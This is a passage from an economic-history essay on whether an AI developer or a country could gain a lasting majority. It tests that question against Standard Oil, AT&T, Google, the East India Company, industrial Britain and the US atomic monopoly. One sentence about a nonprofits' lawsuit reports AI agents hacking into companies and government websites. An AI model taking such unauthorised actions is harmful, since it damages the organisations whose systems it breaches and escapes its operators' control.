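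The second survey also found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in their products or operations and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. A company that already has two suppliers can gradually move work from one to the other without reporting a switch. This makes lock-in weaker than Menlo's figure of 11% suggests.

Switching could become harder as businesses rely on AI for more of their work. An AI agent that handles insurance claims may need access to a dozen internal systems, and the AI developer may store records of how it handled past cases. Another model might behave differently, so the company would have to retest every task. If it had 200 automated tasks and each took two days to check, checking them would take 400 days of staff time, even if the change to the code took an hour. So far there is little evidence of how much time or money such moves take.

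AI may also make it cheaper to leave older suppliers, including IBM. Many mainframe programs are in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and replacing them used to take teams of consultants years. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could automate most of the analysis this requires. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest daily drop since 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). According to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*, Anthropic says the work now takes quarters instead of years, although people still have to supervise it.

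The fall in IBM's shares reflects investors' fears rather than customers' behavior. A few very large companies did postpone mainframe purchases in July, but *Power Systems Has A Great Quarter; System Z, Not So Much* (Morgan, 2026) reports that they wanted the money for AI and other servers, so the delay doesn't mean that they are leaving IBM.

If AI can make sense of decades of COBOL code, it can probably also rewrite the connections between a company's systems and its AI supplier. Customers would find it harder to move the records the supplier keeps on its own computers. AI developers' hold on their customers may therefore depend on whether customers can take those records with them.

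## What governments do about a dominant firm

A government can act against a dominant firm without waiting for customers to leave it. It can break the firm up, take over its powers, or order it to share what its rivals lack. Governments did at least one of these things to Standard Oil, AT&T, Google and the English East India Company. Rivals were often growing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the government achieved. The time each government took also matters, because a company that led in AI might need only months to pull far ahead.

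### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870, when they refined at most a tenth of America's oil. About ten years later they controlled roughly 90% of refining, which mostly meant turning crude oil into kerosene for lamps. They never owned most of the wells. Accounts differ on when their share of refining began to fall. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* puts the share at up to 90% of capacity in the late nineteenth century, while FEE, a foundation that promotes free markets, dates the peak to 1899. By 1911 the share had fallen to about 64%.

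For decades afterwards, most people believed that Standard Oil had ruined its rivals by selling below cost. The economist Aaron Director doubted this on purely logical grounds, and McGee (1958) set out to check whether he was right. Suppose one company sells 75 of every 100 barrels and cuts its price to $1 below cost. It loses $75 while its rivals together lose $25, and they can shut their refineries until the price recovers. The company would usually do better to buy them. McGee concluded that Standard Oil had mostly done that and had not regularly waged price wars. But an occasional price war could still have paid if it frightened other refiners into selling their businesses cheaply.

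The railroads gave refiners another reason to sell. Standard Oil received rebates on its freight from 1868, according to Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* In some later years it also received drawbacks, which were payments on oil that its competitors shipped. Suppose a railroad charged $1 a barrel and gave Standard Oil a rebate and a drawback of 20 cents each. Standard Oil would pay 80 cents to ship its own barrel, and a competitor would pay $1, of which 20 cents would go to Standard Oil. Large, regular shipments might save a railroad enough to justify the rebate, but they can't justify the drawback, because Standard Oil did nothing to make its competitor's oil cheaper to carry.

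Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, explain why the railroads helped Standard Oil. Refineries were easy to build, unlike railroads, and the railroads wanted to stop undercutting one another. Standard Oil shipped so much oil that it could hold each railroad to an agreed share of the traffic by moving shipments between them, so a railroad that secretly cut its rates would gain little. In return, the railroads helped Standard Oil acquire other refineries and kept new ones out. If this explanation is right, Standard Oil gained control of most refining through its hold on transport, which was the real chokepoint.

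Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, writes that nearly everyone now accepts that preferential railroad rates were crucial to Standard Oil's success. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, thinks that success is still poorly understood. He notes that Standard Oil monopolized refining before it extended its control to pipelines, so pipelines can explain how it kept its majority of refining but not how it gained that majority. The same is probably true of economies of scale. The business historian Alfred Chandler estimated that the company cut the cost of refining a gallon of kerosene from about 1.5 cents to half a cent, but it did this in the 1880s by closing small refineries it already controlled.

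Rivals gained ground on Standard Oil after 1901, when drillers struck huge amounts of oil at Spindletop in Texas. Gulf and Texaco grew up around the new fields, while Standard Oil had built its business on eastern oil and kerosene. Customers were also turning to electric light and buying petrol for cars. The Texas government helped the rivals too, by using state antitrust laws to keep Standard Oil from expanding there.

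The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. If its share fell steadily from 90% in 1880 to 64% in 1911, the same rate of decline would have taken it below half around 1928 without a break-up. If FEE's date for the peak is right, the decline was faster and the share would have fallen below half around 1918. The break-up therefore probably ended the company's majority roughly seven to seventeen years early.

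The breakup of Standard Oil did not harm its owners. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in all 34 companies, and the shares rose sharply. Rockefeller's fortune roughly tripled to about $900 million by 1913. Because the companies had the same owners and mostly sold in different regions, they had little reason to compete at first. The economic historian Zorina Khan, writing for Bowdoin College, takes the successors' later growth as proof that there were sound economic reasons for Standard Oil's size. But her list of successors includes Gulf and Texaco, which had been Standard Oil's rivals, and the spread of the car enriched almost every oil company. Two of the actual successors, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

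### AT&T

American governments protected AT&T's majority for much longer than they attacked it. Alexander Graham Bell's company, which later became AT&T, controlled the telephone business until his main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered, and by 1907 they had nearly half of the country's telephones. AT&T responded by buying many of them and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines.

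In little more than a decade, rivals had almost ended AT&T's majority of American telephones. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T agreed to connect independent telephone companies to its network and stop buying direct competitors. Congress relaxed the limit on purchases in 1921. Regulators controlled AT&T's prices but generally kept competitors out, on the theory that telephone service was a natural monopoly. Regulation helped AT&T's majority last another seventy years, and its share was about 80% by the 1930s.

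The government sued again in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of unregulated businesses such as computers. The settlement opened up 7,820 patents, many of them from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited these patents and similar ones that the settlement didn't affect. Citations of the Bell patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

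But the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. An inventor who used a Bell patent to make a better hearing aid could sell it to anyone. An inventor who made a better telephone switch still had to sell it to AT&T, which bought from its own factory. Access to a dominant firm's technology therefore helped little where the firm still controlled the customers. (Citations count inventions, not their value, so the effect on the economy could have been larger or smaller than 17%.)

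Regulators began to admit competitors in 1969, when they let MCI, a small company, offer private long-distance lines. The government sued AT&T for the third time in 1974, and the company settled in January 1982. Two years later it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. Its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. This time inventors could sell to buyers other than AT&T. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later estimated that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by about 19% after the break-up, mostly because of companies unconnected with AT&T.

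Rivals took AT&T's long-distance customers, but they could hardly have done so without the government. The regional companies kept their local monopolies for years and later merged with one another. One of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### Google search

Google handled 80% of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Microsoft's Bing was second, with 6%. Google paid Apple, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine on their browsers and devices. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

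About half of all American queries went through these exclusive defaults. A search engine learns from which results its users choose, so the agreements also gave Google data that its rivals lacked. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It closed within four years, partly because it had no efficient way to reach users.

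The US federal government and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by using exclusive contracts to keep rivals from becoming good enough to compete. He accepted that Google had the best search engine and had earned much of its success.

In September 2025 he decided what Google had to do about it:

| Proposed remedy | Decision |
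|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Yes, and no default agreement may last more than a year |
| Share data with competitors | Partly: a single copy of some index data, and some data on users' behaviour |
| Supply search results to competitors | Yes, for five years, covering up to 40% of a competitor's queries in the first year and less later |
| Stop paying for default placement | No |
| Sell the Chrome browser | No |
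| Show users a choice of search engines | No |

AI chatbots strongly influenced these decisions. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearings did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. Mehta thought AI companies had the money to compete with Google for default placements, which made him more willing to let Google keep paying for them. He also made AI companies eligible for Google's data and applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, Google's chatbot.

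Brennan (2025) argues in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* that Google is in an exceptional position to extend its search monopoly to AI. The evidence before the court was mixed. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% after it added AI summaries to its results. The threat from generative AI persuaded Judge Mehta to be lenient with Google, but the technology could also strengthen the company.

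The dispute over payments resembles the one over AT&T's patents. Google must now share some of its data, but it can still outbid anyone for the places where people start a search. If Watzinger's results apply here, the data will help competitors less than it would if Google couldn't buy those places. The Justice Department makes a related argument in its appeal, which asks for a ban on the payments but not for the sale of Chrome. Mehta has said he may reconsider a ban if competition doesn't return.

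Google has appealed too. It argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it served their users best. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides had asked to appear as early as 9 December. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October 2026, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. The two sides are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the existing order.

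Other recent attempts to break up technology companies also failed. In November 2025 Meta won a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2020, after a judge found that it didn't have a monopoly in social networking. TikTok had become a major competitor during the case. In 2026 a judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but rejected a break-up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the federal agencies' record in such attempts at "0-3", with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

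### The English East India Company

A government can take control of a dominant firm instead of making room for competitors. Britain did this to the East India Company in stages over 85 years. Elizabeth I had given the company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. After its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the company also became a ruler, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces.

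In 1772 the East India Company couldn't pay its debts and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which limited dividends until the company repaid the loan. The directors also had to show ministers their correspondence about India's government and revenue. The act created a governor-general for Bengal, but his council could outvote him and often did.

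A bill in 1783 would have handed control of the East India Company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against it, and George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject it and then dismissed the government. The next prime minister, William Pitt, got a milder law through Parliament in 1784. It let a board of ministers give the company orders about war, diplomacy and administration, while the directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

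Merchants who wanted to trade with India lobbied against the East India Company's monopoly, and Parliament opened that trade in 1813. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with China in 1833, and the company then stopped trading. It continued to govern much of India under ministers' supervision. In 1857 its own soldiers began a rebellion, and the next year Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown. The shareholders kept a guaranteed dividend of 10.5%, which Indian taxpayers funded, until the company dissolved in 1874.

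Britain had two advantages over the East India Company that a government may not have over a rich AI developer. The company needed a loan in 1773, and for long periods it needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. Even so, ministers did not gain firm control over its policy until 19 years after it began to tax Bengal. Government control also did little for the people under the company's rule, who still had no vote when a foreign government replaced their private ruler.

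The merchants' campaign shows that rivals can also work through the state. Standard Oil's competitors did something similar. Ida Tarbell's articles helped turn the public against the company, and her brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of its chief rivals. According to the Cato Institute, he gave her inside information and checked her work. Pressure from rivals and action by the state therefore partly overlap, since a government often acts because competitors ask it to.

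### How long governments took

| | Peak share | Years above half | What held the share up | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, US refining | About 90%, around 1880 | Over 30 | Cheap rail freight, then pipelines and low costs | New oil fields and rivals, then the break-up |
| AT&T, US telephones | Nearly 100% before 1894, about 80% in the 1930s | About 100 | Patents, then regulation | The break-up |
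| Google, US search queries | Nearly 90% in 2020 | At least 17 so far | Default placement, user data and a good product | |
| East India Company, legal British trade with Asia | Nearly 100% | About 210 with India, 230 with China | A royal charter | Parliament opened the trade |

In the three American cases, the government took at least sixteen years from the time the firm was clearly dominant to the first lasting order against it:

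| Measure | Firm dominant by | Measure took effect | Years from dominance | Years from the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil's break-up | 1880 | 1911 | 31 | 5 |
| AT&T's patent licences | 1880 | 1956 | 76 | 7 |
| AT&T's break-up | 1880 | 1984 | 104 | 9 |
| Judgment against Google | 2009 | 2025 | 16 | 5 |
| Ministers' control of the East India Company | 1765 | 1784 | 19 | |
| End of the company's rule | 1765 | 1858 | 93 | |

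The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, since Google had most of the American market before 2009 and AT&T came close to losing its majority partway through its period. The last column is more reliable, and it suggests that a major antitrust case takes at least five years even when the government wins. An AI developer whose output doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time. In Davidson's example, a company trying to outgrow the world has only nine months before a rival catches up, by which time a court would barely have begun to collect evidence.

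The judgment dates make governments look slower than they are. Firms often change their behaviour because they fear a suit, as U.S. Steel seems to have done. Governments can also act within days when they don't have to prove a case in court. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took over the country's railroads by proclamation. A government that saw an AI company as a threat to national security would probably use powers of this kind instead of an antitrust suit, though it would have to recognize the threat in time.

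American antitrust law may also not cover the case that matters most, in which a developer wins most of the world's business just by having much better AI. The U.S. Steel case established that size alone is not an offence, so such a developer might break no antitrust law, and faster courts would then make no difference.

### Actions against AI companies

Merger reviews could solve part of the timing problem, because companies usually have to notify regulators of a large merger and wait for approval before they complete it. But the biggest deals in AI have mostly been partnerships, in which a cloud company invests in a developer without buying it. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report said the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and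 warned that this could make it harder for them to switch cloud providers and limit other companies' access to computing power. It didn't propose to undo any of the deals.

In March 2025, after 15 months, Britain's competition authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but didn't control it. One AI developer's lead over another is typically shorter than that. In December 2025, the European Commission opened one investigation into Meta's rules on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp and another into Google's use of publishers' material in its AI products.

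These authorities were mainly worried that companies that already had power in markets such as cloud computing, search or messaging would use it to win in AI. Mehta's order on Gemini is meant to prevent the same thing. It binds a leading AI developer for six years, unless the appeals court overturns it, and is more restrictive than any outcome of the partnership reviews.

Other lawsuits concern safety. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for marketing ChatGPT as safe. The state alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A win for Florida could change how OpenAI sells ChatGPT but would affect the company's market share only indirectly.

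A suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 goes much further. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they rely on a California law against unfair competition, but their complaint isn't about monopoly. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They cite incidents in which AI agents hacked into companies and government websites, and warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could destroy humanity.

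The nonprofits will have to show that they were harmed themselves, and they say they were because they had to divert money and staff from other work. Even if they succeed, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that President Trump wants to speed up. Congress might act first, since the Democrats who won control of it in November have stressed the need to regulate AI.

An order of this kind would prevent any of the five companies from pulling further ahead of the other four by releasing a better model. But developers outside the suit, including those in China, could keep working and catch up. The order would therefore make it less likely that one American company gained a majority, and more likely that a foreign one did.

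## How long one country's technological lead lasts

An American judge can hold back American companies but not foreign ones, so how long a country stays ahead depends mostly on how quickly other countries learn to do the same things. Davidson's main precedent for a country pulling far ahead is Britain during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo's argument about leaks draws on the American atomic bomb. Both countries passed laws to keep their technology from reaching other countries.

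### Britain's share of world industry

Britain industrialized first, but it never made most of the world's manufactured goods. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much each country contributed, counting goods that people made by hand as well as the output of factories. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reprints his percentages for 1750 to 1900, and the last column adds his estimates for 1913:

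| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| All of Europe | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 56.6 |

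An alternative series, reproduced in *statistics of industrial revolution* (2012), puts Britain's share at 31.8% in 1870 and 14.0% in 1913. The 1870 figure is probably higher because this series leaves out much of Asia's handicraft production. Britain's share is well below half in both series.

Britain did produce most of the world's output in some of the industries that relied most on the new technology. The Victorian Web (2001) quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm's estimates that in the mid-nineteenth century Britain produced perhaps two-thirds of the world's coal, half its iron, and about half its commercially produced cotton cloth. It also made five-sevenths of the world's steel, though the world made little steel then. Yet Hobsbawm thought it produced less than a third of all manufactured goods.

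Britain's share of coal production fell while its output kept rising. Among six European countries in a collection of statistics from Fordham University, Britain's share fell from 66% in the early 1860s to 46% in the early 1900s, while its output rose from 86 million to 230 million tonnes a year. The collection leaves out the United States, where output was growing even faster. If American coal is included, Britain's share of the world total probably fell below half in the 1870s.

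### How British machines reached other countries

Parliament tried to stop British technology from spreading. In 1719 it outlawed recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from 1774 it banned exports of textile machinery and later of other machines.

The bans did not keep the new machines in Britain for long. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. By 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had opened a mill near Düsseldorf with machines copied from Arkwright's. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized how the machines worked and sailed for America in 1789. His copies were spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were living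 on the Continent by 1825.

Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last ban on machine exports in 1843. British machine makers had pressed for the 1843 repeal because they wanted foreign orders, much as Davidson expects American AI companies to want foreign customers.

It took far longer for a country to catch up across its whole economy than to copy a machine. Bairoch also estimated industrial output per head, and Macmillan reprints an index of these figures in which Britain's level in 1900 equals 100. By finding the year when Britain passed each level, we can estimate how many years behind a follower was:

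| | Output per head (index) | When Britain reached that level | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1860 | 15 | About 1790 | 70 |
| Germany, 1913 | 85 | About 1878 | 35 |
| United States, 1860 | 21 | About 1817 | 43 |
| United States, 1900 | 69 | About 1864 | 36 |
| United States, 1913 | 126 | Not yet | Ahead |

Germany had its first modern cotton mill fifteen years after Arkwright's patent, but in 1860 its industry as a whole was still about seventy years behind Britain's. To catch up, it needed railways, coal mines, banks, and many more people who could build and repair machines.

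Britain's seventy-year lead gave it only about four times Germany's industrial output per head, because growth was slow. In Davidson's example, a 14-year lead is enough for one country to produce nearly everything, but only once output doubles every two years.

China and India did not catch up. China's index fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913, and India's from 7 to 2, as factory goods displaced the work of local spinners and weavers. Agustín Bénétrix and his co-authors found that rapid industrialization began in poorer countries in the late nineteenth century but peaked only between 1950 and 1973. The spread of technology ended Britain's lead over America and Germany within about 140 years, but it left most of the world's people further behind than before.

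### Whether Britain's rise is a guide to America's

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson estimates that the United States could reach about 70% of world output, assuming an eightfold rise like Britain's. He applies the increase to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which goes from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73% of the total.

The eightfold figure depends on when the count begins. Davidson starts in 1500, about 260 years before the Industrial Revolution. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain, including Ireland, had 1.1% of world GDP in 1500 and 9.1% at its peak in 1870. By 1913 it was down to 8.3%. Here is what happens to Davidson's calculation if the count begins later and still ends in 1870:

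| Starting year | Britain's share of world GDP | Rise in Britain's ratio to the rest of the world by 1870 | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 9.0 times | 75% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.4 times | 53% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8 times | 38% |

Maddison gave no figure for 1750 or 1760, when most historians would start, but the result must lie between the last two rows. On that basis, an AI transition that resembled the Industrial Revolution would bring the United States close to half of world output, the threshold in Davidson's argument, but perhaps not over it.

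Much of the increase since 1500 also came from population. Britain's share of the world's people rose from about 0.9% to 2.5% by 1870, and its income per person roughly tripled relative to the rest of the world's. Together these produce the eightfold rise. If American income per person tripled in the same way and population shares didn't change, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 25:75 to 75:75, giving America half of world output. Davidson could reply that AI would do the work of a larger population, as his model assumes, but then the case for 70% depends on the model, and British history adds little to it.

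Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, notes that Maddison's figures for before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". A share estimated at 1.1% in 1500 could easily have been 0.8% or 1.5%, and either would change the multiple a good deal.

A rise from 1% to 9% may also be easier than one from 25% to 73%. Britain could always trade with a rest of the world at least ten times its size. *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an estimate that without this trade, British incomes per person would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%. The United States would begin with a rest of the world three times its size, and at 73%, the rest would be only about three-eighths of its size. AI might reduce the need for foreign customers, but we can't infer from Britain's growth whether it would.

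The same post concludes that Britain gained little on its neighbours, and that the main gap opened between Western Europe and everyone else. Bairoch's figures fit this, with Europe as a whole making more than half of the world's manufactured goods from about 1860 until at least 1913. This pattern is closer to Davidson's scenario of a bloc of allies outgrowing the rest than to one country doing so alone, although Europe's governments never acted together.

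### American manufacturing after 1945

The United States came closer to a majority. Its output in the 1920s already exceeded that of the other six great powers combined, according to a history quoted in *American economic history* (2005). Many writers say that by 1945 it made half of all the world's goods. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy repeats a more careful claim, that the United States did more than half of the world's manufacturing but produced only a third of its goods of all kinds, including food and raw materials.

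No one has a reliable figure for world manufacturing in 1945, because Germany, Japan, China and the Soviet Union kept poor records or none during the worst of the fighting. But the claim that the United States accounted for half of it is reasonable for a year or two around 1945, though it depends on how much had been destroyed elsewhere. Bairoch put the American share at 31.4% in 1938, and American industrial output roughly doubled by the end of the war. If output in the rest of the world had stayed the same, the American share would have been 48%. If it had fallen by a quarter, the share would have been 55%. By 1953, the next year that Bairoch estimated, the share was 44.7%.

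America's share of world GDP was much lower, because most of the world's output was food, housing and services that other countries still supplied for themselves. Maddison estimated that share at 27% for 1950.

The war did not make American factories more efficient either. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, fell by 1.4% a year. By 1948, a factory produced about 9% less from the same resources than in 1941. Field argues that switching suddenly to military products and then back again lowered productivity by more than the experience of building thousands of ships and aircraft raised it. Many people had assumed that workers would learn to produce more from this experience. America's high share in 1945 came from using idle workers and machines while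 its competitors were being bombed, so that share was likely to fall once they rebuilt.

American policy made the share fall faster. In 1944 the US Treasury proposed stripping Germany of its heavy industry, and the first plans for Japan included shipping factories abroad as reparations. By 1948 the government had turned against both ideas because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, paid for European managers to tour American factories, and let Japan sell freely in the American market. American companies also sold their technology. In the early 1950s Western Electric licensed the transistor to the Japanese firm that became Sony.

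Other countries recovered quickly. Time reported United Nations figures showing that industrial production in the non-communist world nearly tripled in the 25 years after 1938, while Japan's quadrupled. Asia and Latin America grew fast but barely increased their share of the total, and Britain's share continued to fall. A minister told Parliament that the UN put Britain's share at 5.8% in 1963 (Hansard, 1976). The American share in Bairoch's series was down to 31.5% by 1980, although American factories were making more than twice as much as in 1953.

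Catching up seems to have been easier than taking the lead. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, Frey (2025) notes that Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and that about two-thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things. This worked well while Japan was improving existing products, but it stalled when the most important innovations moved to software. Frey thinks much the same happened in the coordinated economies of Western Europe.

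According to the data site Voronoi, which uses a different measure, the American share of world manufacturing was 21% in 1980, 28% in 2001 and 17% in 2023. China's share rose from 5% in 1980 to about 30% in 2023. China is now the world's largest manufacturer by a wide margin, and its share is close to the higher estimate of Britain's in 1870.

The United States could have done more to preserve its lead, but chose not to because it valued prosperous allies more than a larger share of world output. A leader in AI might make the same choice for the same reason. But Americans shared so much because another great power threatened them, and a country that expected AI to protect it from every rival would have less need of allies.

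### The atomic monopoly

The United States tried much harder to keep the atomic bomb to itself. It tested the first one in July 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it illegal to share the technology with any other country, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

American officials disagreed about how long the American atomic monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, warned that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty. He was still confident in 1948, when he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, technical skill and number of scientists to come close to repeating the achievement (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear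 Science & History, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014).

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Three weeks later the CIA, which didn't yet know about the Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Britain tested its own in 1952, without American help.

Spies accounted for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that this saved a year or two. Without spies, the Soviet programme might therefore have taken five or six years, still far closer to Bush and Conant's estimate than to Groves's. The most valuable secret may have been that such a bomb would work, which nobody could keep secret after Hiroshima.

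The United States gained little influence from its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. It had only about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. After the monopoly ended, the United States still had more than half of the world's nuclear warheads until the late 1970s, but a smaller Soviet arsenal was enough to make using them extremely dangerous. A majority of such weapons is worth much less than a monopoly, because a rival needs only enough to retaliate.

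### Buying up the world's uranium

Groves expected a long monopoly partly because he thought he controlled the raw material. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to supply their own programme and keep uranium from everyone else. It bought ore around the world with money from a special account that ordinary government auditors didn't check. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) is the fullest history of these purchases.

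The most important source of uranium was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was many times richer than almost any other. In 1944 the Trust's two governments agreed with Belgium to reopen the mine and buy its output. According to *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1946, 68% of it from the Congo, 13% from the Colorado Plateau and 11% from Canada.

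Groves (1945) reported on the world's supplies in a secret letter to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war. These were his estimates:

| Supply | Share that the Trust's countries controlled | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Current uranium output | 97% | |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60% | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade deposits that could be mined in ten years or more if cost didn't matter | 35% | Russia and Argentina |
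| Thorium, another possible fuel | About 65% | |

The third row was the relevant one, although the first makes the Trust's control look nearly complete. Groves wrote that Russia could probably not use its ore unless it "completely disregarded" the cost. Joseph Stalin did disregard it, because he had made the bomb the country's highest priority. A government that believes its survival is at stake doesn't compare the price of its uranium with that of Congolese ore.

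The Soviet Union also needed very little uranium. Groves assumed that an atomic programme could work with a stock of 100 tons of uranium and thorium. If the 9,100 tonnes in the Manhattan Project's stock had been 97% of all the uranium produced, the other 3% would have been about 280 tonnes, nearly three times what he thought a rival needed. A 97% share gives great power over a buyer only if that buyer needs more than the remaining 3%.

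Soviet search teams found over 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, which by some accounts saved the Soviet atomic programme about a year. To get more, the Soviet Union turned to old mining districts on both sides of the border between Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. The Czechoslovak mines had yielded only 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, and an American study at the time cast doubt on whether they could produce much more. The Soviet Union sent in huge numbers of workers, many of whom were forced to go. By 1950 well over 100,000 people were mining uranium in East Germany, which supplied more uranium to the Soviet programme than Soviet mines did.

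Uranium was far more common than Groves believed. Nobody had looked very hard for it before 1940, because it had few uses apart from colouring glass and pottery. An early USGS survey found only about 2,800 tons of uranium in known American ore of reasonable quality, though it left out several promising deposits that nobody had measured. In 1948 the US government guaranteed prospectors a minimum price for ten years and offered bonuses for new discoveries. By 1958 the country's known reserves were about 78 million tons of ore containing 0.27% uranium oxide, or roughly 180,000 tons of uranium.

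Groves admitted most of this in the same letter. He called his figures rough, said the Trust could never control all the world's uranium, and thought new discoveries in China and elsewhere quite likely. He named Russia as one of the few countries with the industrial power to challenge the Trust, but he was wrong to expect the poor quality and high cost of Russia's ore to hold it back. The Dutch East India Company could control nutmeg because it grew on ten small islands. Uranium was harder to control because the Trust could buy only the best ore, and a determined government could use the low-grade ore that remained.

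### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion at home

In all of these cases, the leading country had to worry about what others might copy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that how widely a country itself uses a new technology matters more. He told an interviewer for the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had looked for lessons for competition over AI and found that the evidence went against the usual theory of why some countries overtake others.

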